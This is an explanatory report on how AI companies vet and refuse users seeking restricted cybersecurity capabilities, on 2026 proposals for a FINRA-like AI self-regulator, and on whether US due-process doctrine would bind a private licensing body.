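# Procedural rights of people refused access to dangerous AI capabilities by a licensing body

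## Who is refused dangerous AI capabilities today, and what can they do about it?

AI companies restrict some of their models' more dangerous abilities to users who apply for access. Anyone can ask a chatbot to check code for mistakes, but only users the company has vetted can get its full help with building a working attack on software, and the company turns some applicants away. For now, each company makes these decisions itself. During 2026, people in the AI industry and the US government proposed a private regulator for advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that US brokerage firms must join, and it is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a similar regulator for AI also decided which users may have a restricted capability, it would be a licensing body. The people it refused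 would have an interest in fair procedure, which usually includes notice of the decision, reasons for it, a chance to answer, and an appeal to somebody else.

Applicants to the companies' own programmes get little of this. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described applying as an individual to Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme through which OpenAI loosens its models' safeguards for security work. Anthropic had already approved the researcher for its equivalent programme "without issue", and the researcher passed OpenAI's identity check, which is run by an outside vendor, Persona. OpenAI's site still returned the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." Support staff told the researcher that they could neither find out what was wrong nor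 escalate the case. An OpenAI representative then replied on the forum that staff could not override or explain the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

OpenAI's message joined two quite different outcomes with an "or", so the researcher could not tell which one to contest. The problem may have been a bug, since the site invited another attempt, which would be odd if the application had failed for good. The researcher tried four or five times. An earlier application, sent by mistake through the track for organisations, may have spoiled the individual one. The device may also have been the problem, since a colleague on the same team had got through after a few tries on different devices.

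### Why the companies vet people at all

The programmes described below all concern cybersecurity, where the difficulty is easy to see. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to get into a system. A defender writes one to prove that a suspected flaw is real and needs fixing now. An attacker writes the same program to break in. Taking malicious software apart likewise teaches a person how to stop it and how to write it. OpenAI makes the point in its enterprise application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, where it calls these capabilities force multipliers for defenders and accepts that malicious actors may seek to exploit the same tools. (Biology has the same problem: knowing what makes a pathogen spread is useful for making vaccines and for making weapons.)

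The main difference between a defender and an attacker is permission. It is a crime for a stranger to attack a bank's systems with the same commands that a penetration tester hired by the bank would use. A model that sees only the text of a request can't reliably tell the two apart. Blocking every such request would fail defenders and allowing them all would help attackers, so AI companies now base part of the decision on who is asking. They therefore take applications for access, and refuse some of them.

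Wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly refusing one can both cause harm. OpenAI concedes in the same form that its checks on identity and intended use will not prevent all misuse. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on US models had hampered its defence, according to a *Fortune* story listed in Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). The obstacle in that case was the models' guardrails, not a rejected application, but a defender whom a company wrongly refuses faces the same guardrails.

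### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's access rules set out two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces the model's refusals for work such as sorting reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. It can also give access to specialised "Cyber" models, though the newest requires separate approval.

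Individuals, who must be at least 18, apply through one form and governments through another. Businesses apply inside the product, where any employee can start the application but an administrator must approve and submit it. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although some hold Red as an exception. On OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals, so an independent researcher cannot apply for looser safeguards on those models, however good their record. Even a generous right to appeal refusals would not help them, because nobody has considered and refused their case.

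The identity check comes next. Individuals complete it online, through Persona in the forum case. For a large company, it may be an intake process that OpenAI runs for the whole organisation.

OpenAI then reviews the application, weighing the identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor concerns how useful the applicant is, not how safe. Someone with a clean record and an honest purpose could fail on it and would have no way of knowing, because OpenAI does not publish how much each factor counts. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

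After approval, an administrator or the user still has to enable the reduced refusals. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak (August 2026 version) has the clearest statement of what happens to people who fail. It says that applicants should review the requirements and follow the instructions in the notice, that support cannot override the result or give details about it, and that there are no retries or appeals. The November rules do not relax any of this, and they refer individuals back to the guide for eligibility requirements.

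Under the same guide, if OpenAI's safeguards block a clearly defensive request, an approved user can send in the error message, the time and a short description of the task, and OpenAI will investigate. A refused applicant, however, cannot have the application reviewed again.

A rule against appeals matters more when the process makes mistakes, and by OpenAI's own account its process has. The August guide includes the question "Why did I lose access to Daybreak Blue?" OpenAI answered that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and had removed access from the individual accounts affected. It called this its own error and apologised, but did not describe the fault. Because OpenAI removed access after correcting the fault, the fault had probably let some people in without a proper check, but this is a guess. OpenAI asked the people affected to apply again under its current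 eligibility requirements, and warned that they might not get their access back.

Another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, shows how some users experienced this. One user had worked without trouble for about two months before a cybersecurity task triggered a flag and verification stopped working. Several repeatedly passed the identity check, but the site kept asking them to restart it. One reported months of exchanges with support, which had requested screen recordings of highly sensitive material. That user asked for either a fix or a written explanation.

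These complaints are evidence of the kinds of error that happen, but not of how often they happen. People whom OpenAI approved in a few minutes have no reason to post, and there is no count of applications to compare the complaints with. OpenAI may also have been right to keep out some of the people complaining. Readers can't tell from a forum post whether a refusal was right, and applicants can't tell either when they get no reasons and no review.

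### Refusal, revocation and failed verification

OpenAI eventually answered that second thread by sorting the complaints according to cause, and the sorting is useful well beyond OpenAI. Three different things can leave a person without access:

- **Failed identity verification.** The check on who the applicant is did not succeed or did not finish. The photo was blurred, the document had expired, the page hung. Nobody has yet judged whether this person should have the capability.
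- **Refusal.** The company has considered the application and decides not to give the applicant access that they have not had before.
- **Revocation.** The company withdraws access that it had already granted.

Failed identity checks, refused applications and revocations call for different remedies. Someone who fails an identity check mostly needs another try, or a person to look at their passport. A refused applicant needs to know what counted against them, because otherwise they can only guess what to change in a second application. Delay hurts a user whose access is revoked more, because they may have half-finished client work and staff trained on the tool. In a revocation, the company also usually has a record of what the person did with the capability, whereas in a refusal it is predicting what a stranger would do. If that record shows an attack in progress, the company has a reason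 to act before it hears from the user, which it seldom has with an applicant who does not yet have access.

OpenAI blurred these distinctions twice. Its message to the researcher covered both a failed check and an ineligible account, even though OpenAI tells people with a technical fault to retry and people it has denied that they cannot. When it revoked Blue users' access because of its own error, it treated them as new applicants who had to prove again that they qualified. A licensing body that misclassified a case in this way would tend to offer the wrong remedy.

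Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats these events more separately. A person who fails its identity check gets several attempts, can switch to another government-issued document, and can then ask for help through a form. A person whose account Anthropic has banned can file an appeal, which its safeguards team investigates. A ban closes the whole account rather than withdrawing one capability. Refusals from Anthropic's security programme follow separate rules.

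### What Anthropic and Google offer

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work like incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for this top tier with the US government, whose involvement is relevant to whether the Constitution could apply to such decisions.

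An independent researcher does better at Anthropic than at OpenAI in one respect. Every Anthropic access tier, including the one open to individuals, covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tier determines which safeguards Anthropic loosens.

Anthropic is also much more specific about the evidence it wants. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify for consideration with one proof from a list, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted report, contract document or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic warns that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval. Still, a firm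 that is refused can compare its application with the list to see what was missing, so the list partly substitutes for a statement of reasons.

Some of the grounds for refusal have nothing to do with paperwork. In the October 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic listed general factors behind its decisions, including whether the organisation's main business is defensive, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, and whether the law where it operates might compel it to hand over access. Anthropic also considers whom the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An organisation might dispute any of these findings, for example because it has fewer military customers than Anthropic thinks. But Anthropic does not promise in that version to tell an applicant which factor decided the case, and it names no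 route of appeal.

A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends this if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Someone who applied for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one receives the lower one while the review continues. These options are better than a flat bar, and for many people they are probably enough. Reapplying lets the company consider better evidence, but it is not an appeal, in which someone would review whether the first decision was wrong on the evidence already submitted. If the reviewer misread a document or mistook one firm for another with a similar name, sending the same documents a week later may well produce the same answer.

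The two programmes' rules compare as follows. The OpenAI entries on reasons, retry and appeal come from its August 2026 guide. The Anthropic entries on reasons and appeal come from its October 2026 rules.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to individuals | Blue only | Defense Access only |
| Notice | A notice with instructions. In the forum case, one message covered both a failed check and an ineligible account | Email with a decision or a request for more information, and a status page. Target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access (currently slower), none for Specialized Access |
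| Reasons | Support cannot give details of a specific result | A general list of factors, with no promise of individual reasons |
| Retry after refusal | None | New application after seven days |
| Appeal against refusal | None | None named |
| Loss of access | Users who lost Blue through OpenAI's error may reapply, with no guarantee | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies |

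Anthropic, like OpenAI, lets members challenge individual blocks. In a September 2026 email to a member, Anthropic (2026) pointed to a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that its team would review the block. It added that some work, such as developing ransomware, stays off limits whatever a member's status.

Other people never get a decision because they have nowhere to apply. In the thread *Cyber blocks* on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, a developer of security software wrote that Anthropic's safeguards were blocking most of their prompts. Anthropic told them to request access through Cursor, but Cursor replied that it was still working on this and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

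When Google announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software vulnerabilities, in July 2026, it limited access at first to governments and trusted partners, as Kahn reported. A company that picks its users this way produces few formal refusals, since most people who would like access never get to ask. They lack the capability just as a rejected applicant does, and they have even less to contest.

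### The proposals for an AI self-regulator

In all these programmes, the company that sells the model writes the rules, decides the case and hears the complaint, if anyone does. The 2026 proposals would put the companies under a separate institution called a self-regulatory organization (SRO). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) defines an SRO as a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. Membership is mandatory, the industry funds the SRO, and the agency can direct it or veto its actions. The SRO's rules have the force of law for members, and a member who loses a case can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used SROs for finance, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

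In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The thresholds might be based on computing power, revenue or research spending. In his example, a laboratory's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so the laboratory must complete further safety tests before release. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company.

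Google took up the idea in June, when *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Its members would be companies that had developed a "frontier" model, the industry's term for the most capable models. The proposal includes one procedural protection of the kind a refused applicant might want, but it applies only to developers. After an audit, a developer should have the chance to address the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report.

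The following month Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, to which laboratories would submit new models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

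Days later it emerged that the government was considering something similar. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The proposal followed a series of improvised interventions. In June the government had imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of them. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, as Thomas recounts. For a short time, the US government had decided who could use a model based on nationality, with no application process.

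The proposals did not turn any of that experience into a rule about users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the plans of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as including bodies that "can limit access to frontier systems deemed too dangerous". This more naturally means that the body could hold back a model's release, as Hassabis describes, though it could also be stretched to cover vetting individual users. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy use "access" in a list of unresolved design questions to mean the regulator's own access to the companies' models.

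Thomas's July article comes closest to covering users, in two places. First, companies that deploy open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) would answer to the supervising agency, could deploy only models on a cleared register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Second, the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests might need a personal licence from the SRO. Granting or refusing that licence would be a true licensing decision about an individual. But safety officers work for the company that builds the model, and Thomas does not propose a licence for a penetration tester who wants to use it. He also calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals so far, since they do not explain what happens when a developer contests a finding. The proposals contain no procedure for developers' customers.

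The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the collaboration on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

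*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李佳 (Li Jia), gives a fuller account of the same report and lists four tasks for SAFA: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, working out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself or how membership would work, and Stan adds that its enforcement powers were still undecided. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models. This worry would be stronger for a body that licensed users, since some of the security firms applying to it would compete with its founders' own security products.

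These proposals call for testing models, accrediting auditors and setting binding rules for the companies that build the models, but none calls for licensing users. The rest of this report is about a licensing body for users, which extends these proposals and would change the institution in at least two ways.

One difference between users and the members of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) is their size and standing. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, all companies with lawyers and political influence, and most with a vote on the rules. Users would be far more numerous, many of them individuals, and would have no vote. FINRA is a better guide here than the AI proposals modelled on it, because it controls entry for individual brokers as well as for more than 3,000 firms.

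SAFA, as the companies planned it in September, also has no government agency supervising it, so it is not an SRO on Thomas's definition. A broker who loses before FINRA can take the case to the SEC and then to a federal court. If SAFA in its planned form took over the vetting of users, a refused applicant could not challenge the decision outside SAFA unless some other body of law allowed it.

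## Does the Constitution bind a private licensing body?

A refused applicant's lawyer would look for such a law first in the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. Due process here means fair procedure, usually notice and some chance to be heard. Brokers have argued for decades that FINRA owes them due process, and no court has agreed. A private licensing body built like FINRA would probably win the same argument. Even if it lost, first-time applicants would gain less than existing license holders, because due process protects what people already have much better than what they are asking for.

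The Constitution limits governments, and leaves private people and companies free to decide whom they deal with, subject to federal and state statutes. It doesn't require a software company to hold a hearing before turning down a customer, or a newspaper before turning down an article. The Supreme Court has defended this limit as a protection for private liberty, since otherwise judges could second-guess any private decision about whom to hire, publish or admit. The limit hurts people whom a powerful private organisation shuts out of a market, because the exclusion feels the same to them as one ordered by a government.

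### When a private body counts as government

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, for refusing to display his political billboard. Although the statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for purposes of individual rights. The government had created the corporation by special law to further governmental objectives, and had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The President chose six of the nine, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Eugene H. Kim v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2023) notes.

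Courts read "permanent" strictly. The federal government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that Fannie Mae was still not part of the government because that control was not permanent.

The Constitution can still bind a body that fails the *Lebron* test when a particular decision is really the government's. Lawyers call this state action. In *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a private body's conduct counts as state action in "a few limited circumstances", for example when the body performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, when the government compels it to act as it did, or when the two act jointly. In that case, a nonprofit that New York City had designated to run its public-access television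 channels suspended two producers' access after they made a film criticising it. The producers lost by five votes to four, because running such channels had never been a function of government alone.

A body that is part of the government is bound by the whole Constitution, including its rules on appointing officials, but a private body whose conduct counts as state action is bound only for that conduct. The court in *Kim* gave the example of Xerox, a contractor that had carried out the denial of some patients' prescription drug coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The D.C. Circuit treated those denials as state action for due process purposes, but that did not mean the President had to appoint Xerox's managers.

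The Xerox case is encouraging for refused applicants because it involved a private company refusing individuals. But the case concerned Medicaid, which is the government's own benefit. The capability that a penetration tester wants from OpenAI belongs to OpenAI, so a licensing body would stand between two private parties.

### How courts have applied the tests to FINRA

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, set the pattern in *Desiderio v. NASD* (1999). A broker argued that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, violated her constitutional rights by requiring brokers to accept an arbitration clause in order to register. The court rejected her argument. It held that detailed regulation of a business does not make the business's actions the government's, and that the government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or significantly encouraged it. In *D.L.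 Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), the NASD had demanded testimony from brokers whom federal prosecutors were also investigating. The brokers thought the prosecutors were using the NASD to get around the Fifth Amendment. The same court held that co-operation with federal officials had not made the NASD's demands state action.

*Kim* applies both tests most fully. FINRA had accused a broker, Eugene Kim, of misleading investors in a private share offering, and wanted a $30,000 fine and the return of about $16,000 in profits. Kim asked the court to stop FINRA's case. Applying *Lebron*, the court found that private organisations had formed FINRA by a merger in 2007, that FINRA's members chose its 22 directors, and that it received no public money. The court contrasted FINRA with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. Congress created that board,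 the SEC appoints its five members, and both sides in an earlier Supreme Court case had agreed that it was part of the government.

Kim's state action argument also failed. Brokers had regulated themselves since the 1790s, so regulating them had never been solely a government function. The SEC had not told FINRA to investigate him and would not be involved in his case unless he appealed. But *Kim* is weaker authority on due process than it looks. The ruling was preliminary, Kim's side had conceded that the government did not control FINRA's board, and his due process claim failed because he had not answered an argument about jurisdiction. The court discussed state action mainly because he had used it to challenge how FINRA's officials are appointed.

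Judge Beryl Howell of the same court ruled directly on the due process claim on 23 April 2026, in *Scottsdale Capital Advisors v. FINRA*. The plaintiffs were Scottsdale and its affiliate Alpine Securities, which FINRA had been trying to expel. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that they argued FINRA became a state actor by both bringing disciplinary cases and deciding them. Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts. She held that a private decision does not become state action merely because the government may later adopt it.

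Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her as adding that it is "undoubtedly" state action when the SEC confirms, ratifies or enforces a FINRA decision. This qualification would help a refused applicant, because it means the Constitution binds the SEC when it reviews a decision, though not FINRA when it first makes one.

FINRA's own adjudicators adopted Howell's reasoning within two weeks. In order 26-13, published as FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), hearing officer Brian Craig rejected the due process arguments of Jeffrey Stanley, a former broker representing himself. Stanley said that hearing officers could not be neutral because FINRA paid and promoted them. Craig replied that the Constitution does not apply to FINRA's hearings because FINRA is not a state actor. He also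 found that the motion was nearly six weeks late, which would have been enough to deny it. The order deserves little weight as authority because it is a FINRA employee's ruling about FINRA, but it collects the case law well and shows what a respondent will face in practice.

Craig also made a fallback argument that a licensing body might well copy. Even if Stanley once had a right to due process, Craig wrote, he waived it by registering, because registrants agree to follow FINRA's rules. On the form, applicants submit to FINRA's authority in return for its "receiving and considering" their application. They make this promise before they know the outcome, so similar wording could bind the people a licensing body refuses as well as those it approves. A court might not accept that applicants agreed freely if a statute left them no other way to get the capability.

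Brokers have also claimed a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitles a defendant to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. FINRA's internal appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), has said that *Jarkesy* does not apply to FINRA, which is private and mostly enforces professional standards. Craig followed that view and quoted Howell's remark that private membership organisations need not hold jury trials before fining their members. Howell had dismissed the jury claim on a different ground, that her court lacked jurisdiction over it, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported, and she said it belonged in a federal appeals court. The dispute matters little to refused applicants, because *Jarkesy* concerns penalties and a refusal carries no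 fine.

### The argument that FINRA is government in all but name

FINRA's critics point out that it investigates people for breaking federal law, holds hearings, and can end a career. Judge Justin Walker made this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2023), an emergency order that stopped FINRA from continuing an expedited case to expel Alpine. He called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of the SEC's administrative law judges, whom the Supreme Court had already held to be officers of the United States. Like those judges, FINRA's hearing officers demand testimony, rule on evidence, and punish contempt.

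Walker thought it probably made no difference that a private company employed FINRA's hearing officers. A statute requires FINRA to enforce federal securities law. The SEC vets FINRA's rules and can rewrite them, approves its code of procedure, and can remove directors who fail to enforce the law. Walker wrote that this left "little to no room for private control", and he cited *Halleck* on government compulsion. If he was right, the due process claim should succeed too, since compelled action is state action. He said that fuller argument might change his mind.

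In November 2024, a panel of the same court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the firm had a chance of full SEC review. Walker would have gone further. He described FINRA as probably a private entity, and objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions. This was nearly the opposite of what he had emphasised in 2023, and the law firm Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* calls it ironic.

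If the government controls the licensing body, the body owes applicants due process, but if the government controls it too little, the body may have no right to exercise regulatory power at all under the private nondelegation doctrine. An applicant can plead both theories and let the court choose. But an applicant who wins on the second theory gets no hearing, because the licensing body loses its authority and the decision about access probably goes back to the AI company, which owes no due process.

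In *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina called all of Walker's later opinion persuasive. But it dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so the remark decided nothing and was not a finding that FINRA is a state actor. The court also cited a line of cases giving FINRA absolute immunity from damages for its regulatory work. Courts derived this kind of immunity from the SEC's own immunity as a government agency. FINRA therefore has a government agency's protection from damages suits without the duty to be fair that comes with being one, which is hard to defend except by citing precedent.

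The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm and policy centre, made the broadest attack in July 2026, in a brief supporting a broker named William Kielczewski. Andrews and Morgan (2026) argue in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* that FINRA is a government agency, regardless of its corporate form, because it carries out a licensing scheme for businesses that Congress set up. They rely on a statement in *Lebron* that the government cannot escape its constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form".

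Andrews and Morgan also argue that the question has mattered more since 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the President. If FINRA is constitutional, they argue, Congress can re-create those independent agencies as nonprofits. Their example is a "Federal Trade Corporation" that every company in interstate commerce must join. It could cancel a company's licence to buy and sell nationwide and refuse the company the usual protections on the ground that the corporation is not the government.

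That is close to what a private licensing body for AI could become if the capabilities it controlled became necessary for ordinary work. Morgan (2026) concludes in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His main objection is that nobody has properly appointed the people who would exercise the power, but he also objects that FINRA denies people the full protection of the Bill of Rights.

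Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more torn. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he makes a serious case for delegating AI regulation to private experts, arguing that the government has less expertise than the laboratories and makes rules too slowly. But he warns that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in known ways, and that its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

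The critics are right about how much power FINRA has, but that power is mostly irrelevant under current doctrine. The result under *Lebron* depends on who created the body and who appoints its board, and in the state action cases it depends on who made the particular decision. Walker's 2023 account is weakest on who made the decision, because the SEC's control over FINRA's rules doesn't mean that the SEC decided whom to charge, and Kim's own lawyers conceded that FINRA has discretion over charging. To win, the critics need the higher courts to change the tests or apply them with much more attention to function.

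They may get the chance. One of Alpine's lawyers said in April that the firm would appeal Howell's ruling to the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court had declined in June 2025 to hear an earlier stage of the case. Kielczewski's petition has been before the D.C. Circuit since January 2026, and as of 22 July the court had not scheduled argument. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit consolidated three petitions from Black. Anyone drafting a statute for an AI licensing body now would be doing so before these cases are decided.

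### Four designs for a licensing body

No court has ruled on a licensing body for AI users. The following analysis applies the tests above to four hypothetical bodies, ordered from least to most government involvement.

The Constitution would clearly not bind an industry body without government oversight, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) if it took on vetting. The companies would create the body and choose its board, and no statute would make its approval compulsory. For a constitutional claim, a refused applicant would need to show that a government official was behind that particular refusal.

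If the licensing body were modeled on FINRA, a statute would forbid companies to give anyone the capability without the body's approval, and a federal agency would review refusals. By the reasoning in *Desiderio* and Howell, the refusal itself would probably not be state action, but the agency's decision to uphold it would be. The applicant would therefore have a constitutional right to a fair reviewer but not to a fair first decision.

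Two things would make an AI body more vulnerable than FINRA, though. First, it would have a much shorter history of private regulation to rely on. FINRA's lawyers can point to private rule-making by brokers that goes back to a Philadelphia coffee house in 1790, long before the SEC existed. Private vetting of AI users is very recent, and governments have long licensed dangerous things like explosives and nuclear material. The companies' vetting programmes would still count in the body's favour, because the *Halleck* test requires that government alone has traditionally done the job. Second, Congress might create the body itself, whereas private organisations formed FINRA. That would meet one of the three *Lebron* conditions, though it wouldn't be enough on its own.

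Thomas's plan gives the supervising agency power to direct the self-regulatory organization (SRO) or veto its actions. If the plan were applied to users, that power probably would not make the SRO's refusals state action unless the agency used it. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a heavily regulated private utility cut off a customer's electricity without the notice and hearing she said she was owed. The Supreme Court found no state action, even though the utility had filed its termination rule with the state regulator. But if the agency vetoed an approval or ordered a refusal, the refusal would be the government's. The odd result is that two applicants might be turned away on the same day for the same reason, and only the one in whose case the agency had intervened would have a constitutional claim. Applicants would also need to find out whether the agency had intervened.

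Closer supervision by the agency is the natural answer to the objection that Congress has handed regulatory power to a private company, but the more often the agency directs individual decisions, the easier it becomes to call those decisions state action. A designer who wanted to avoid both objections would have the agency review refusals afterwards and stay out of the initial decision, roughly as the SEC does with FINRA.

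A government-appointed board would resemble the accounting oversight board. If Congress created it by special law for a public purpose, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its members, it would meet the *Lebron* test and due process would apply to every decision. The rules on appointing officials would also apply, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss the members. The board would remain private if the government appointed only a minority of its members or took it over for a year in an emergency.

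### Federal pressure against particular users

The coercion test might matter sooner than any of these designs, because the government has already intervened in access with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Those controls applied to foreign nationals as a class, and due process offers little protection against such a measure. A government that makes a general rule does not owe a hearing to everyone the rule affects. The Supreme Court settled this in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The remedy for a bad general rule is mostly political, or a claim that the rule itself is unlawful. But due process can require a hearing when the government makes a decision about one person based on facts about that person.

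Suppose an official told a licensing body to refuse one named security firm. If the order had legal force, the refusal would be the government's, and the body's private status would not matter. A threat could have the same effect, for example if the official hinted that the body's own federal recognition was at risk. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with the NRA to punish its speech. That case was about free speech, and the NRA sued the regulator, not the insurers. A refused firm would probably do best to sue the official, as the NRA did.

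A mere suggestion from an official is probably not enough, because *Desiderio* requires coercion or significant encouragement. *D.L. Cromwell* shows that a private regulator and the government can investigate the same people at the same time without the Constitution binding the regulator. Anthropic's top access tier is a hard case because Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. If officials share what they know and Anthropic makes up its own mind, a refusal is likely still Anthropic's own decision. But an applicant could argue that the government compelled the refusal or took part in it if Anthropic refuses whenever officials object.

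An applicant who has received a one-line rejection would find any of this very hard to prove. The evidence would be in emails and calls between the body and the government, and a court usually requires some specific factual allegations before it orders anyone to disclose such evidence. An applicant who doesn't know that officials were involved has no reason to sue.

### What a first-time applicant would gain

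If a court holds that the Constitution does apply, the applicant must still show that the refusal deprived them of liberty or property. The leading case is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a state university in Wisconsin, which told him that it would not rehire him and gave him no reason or hearing. The university was part of the government, so nobody doubted that the Constitution bound it. Roth lost because he had not shown that the decision deprived him of liberty or property.

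The Court said that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. A need, a desire or a one-sided expectation is not enough. The claim must come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute, a contract or a settled understanding. Roth's contract ended on a fixed date and entitled him to nothing afterwards.

Most applicants for a restricted AI capability are in a weaker position than Roth, who had held the job. Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria leave both companies free to refuse. If a licensing body kept such criteria, it would be very hard to argue that any applicant was entitled to approval, because the Supreme Court has held that a benefit is not an entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion. The closest government comparison may be the security clearance, and in *Department of the Navy v.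 Egan* (1988) the Court said that nobody has a right to one.

If the licensing body's own rules required it to approve anyone who proves their identity, holds a listed accreditation and has no record of misuse, an applicant who met all three conditions could claim an entitlement. That claim might still fail. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court remarked that it had never held that applicants for benefits, as opposed to people already receiving them, have a protected claim, although some federal appeals courts have since accepted such claims. A user facing revocation has a stronger claim because they already have access. But that claim would also be weaker if the body reserved the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, as Anthropic does for some violations.

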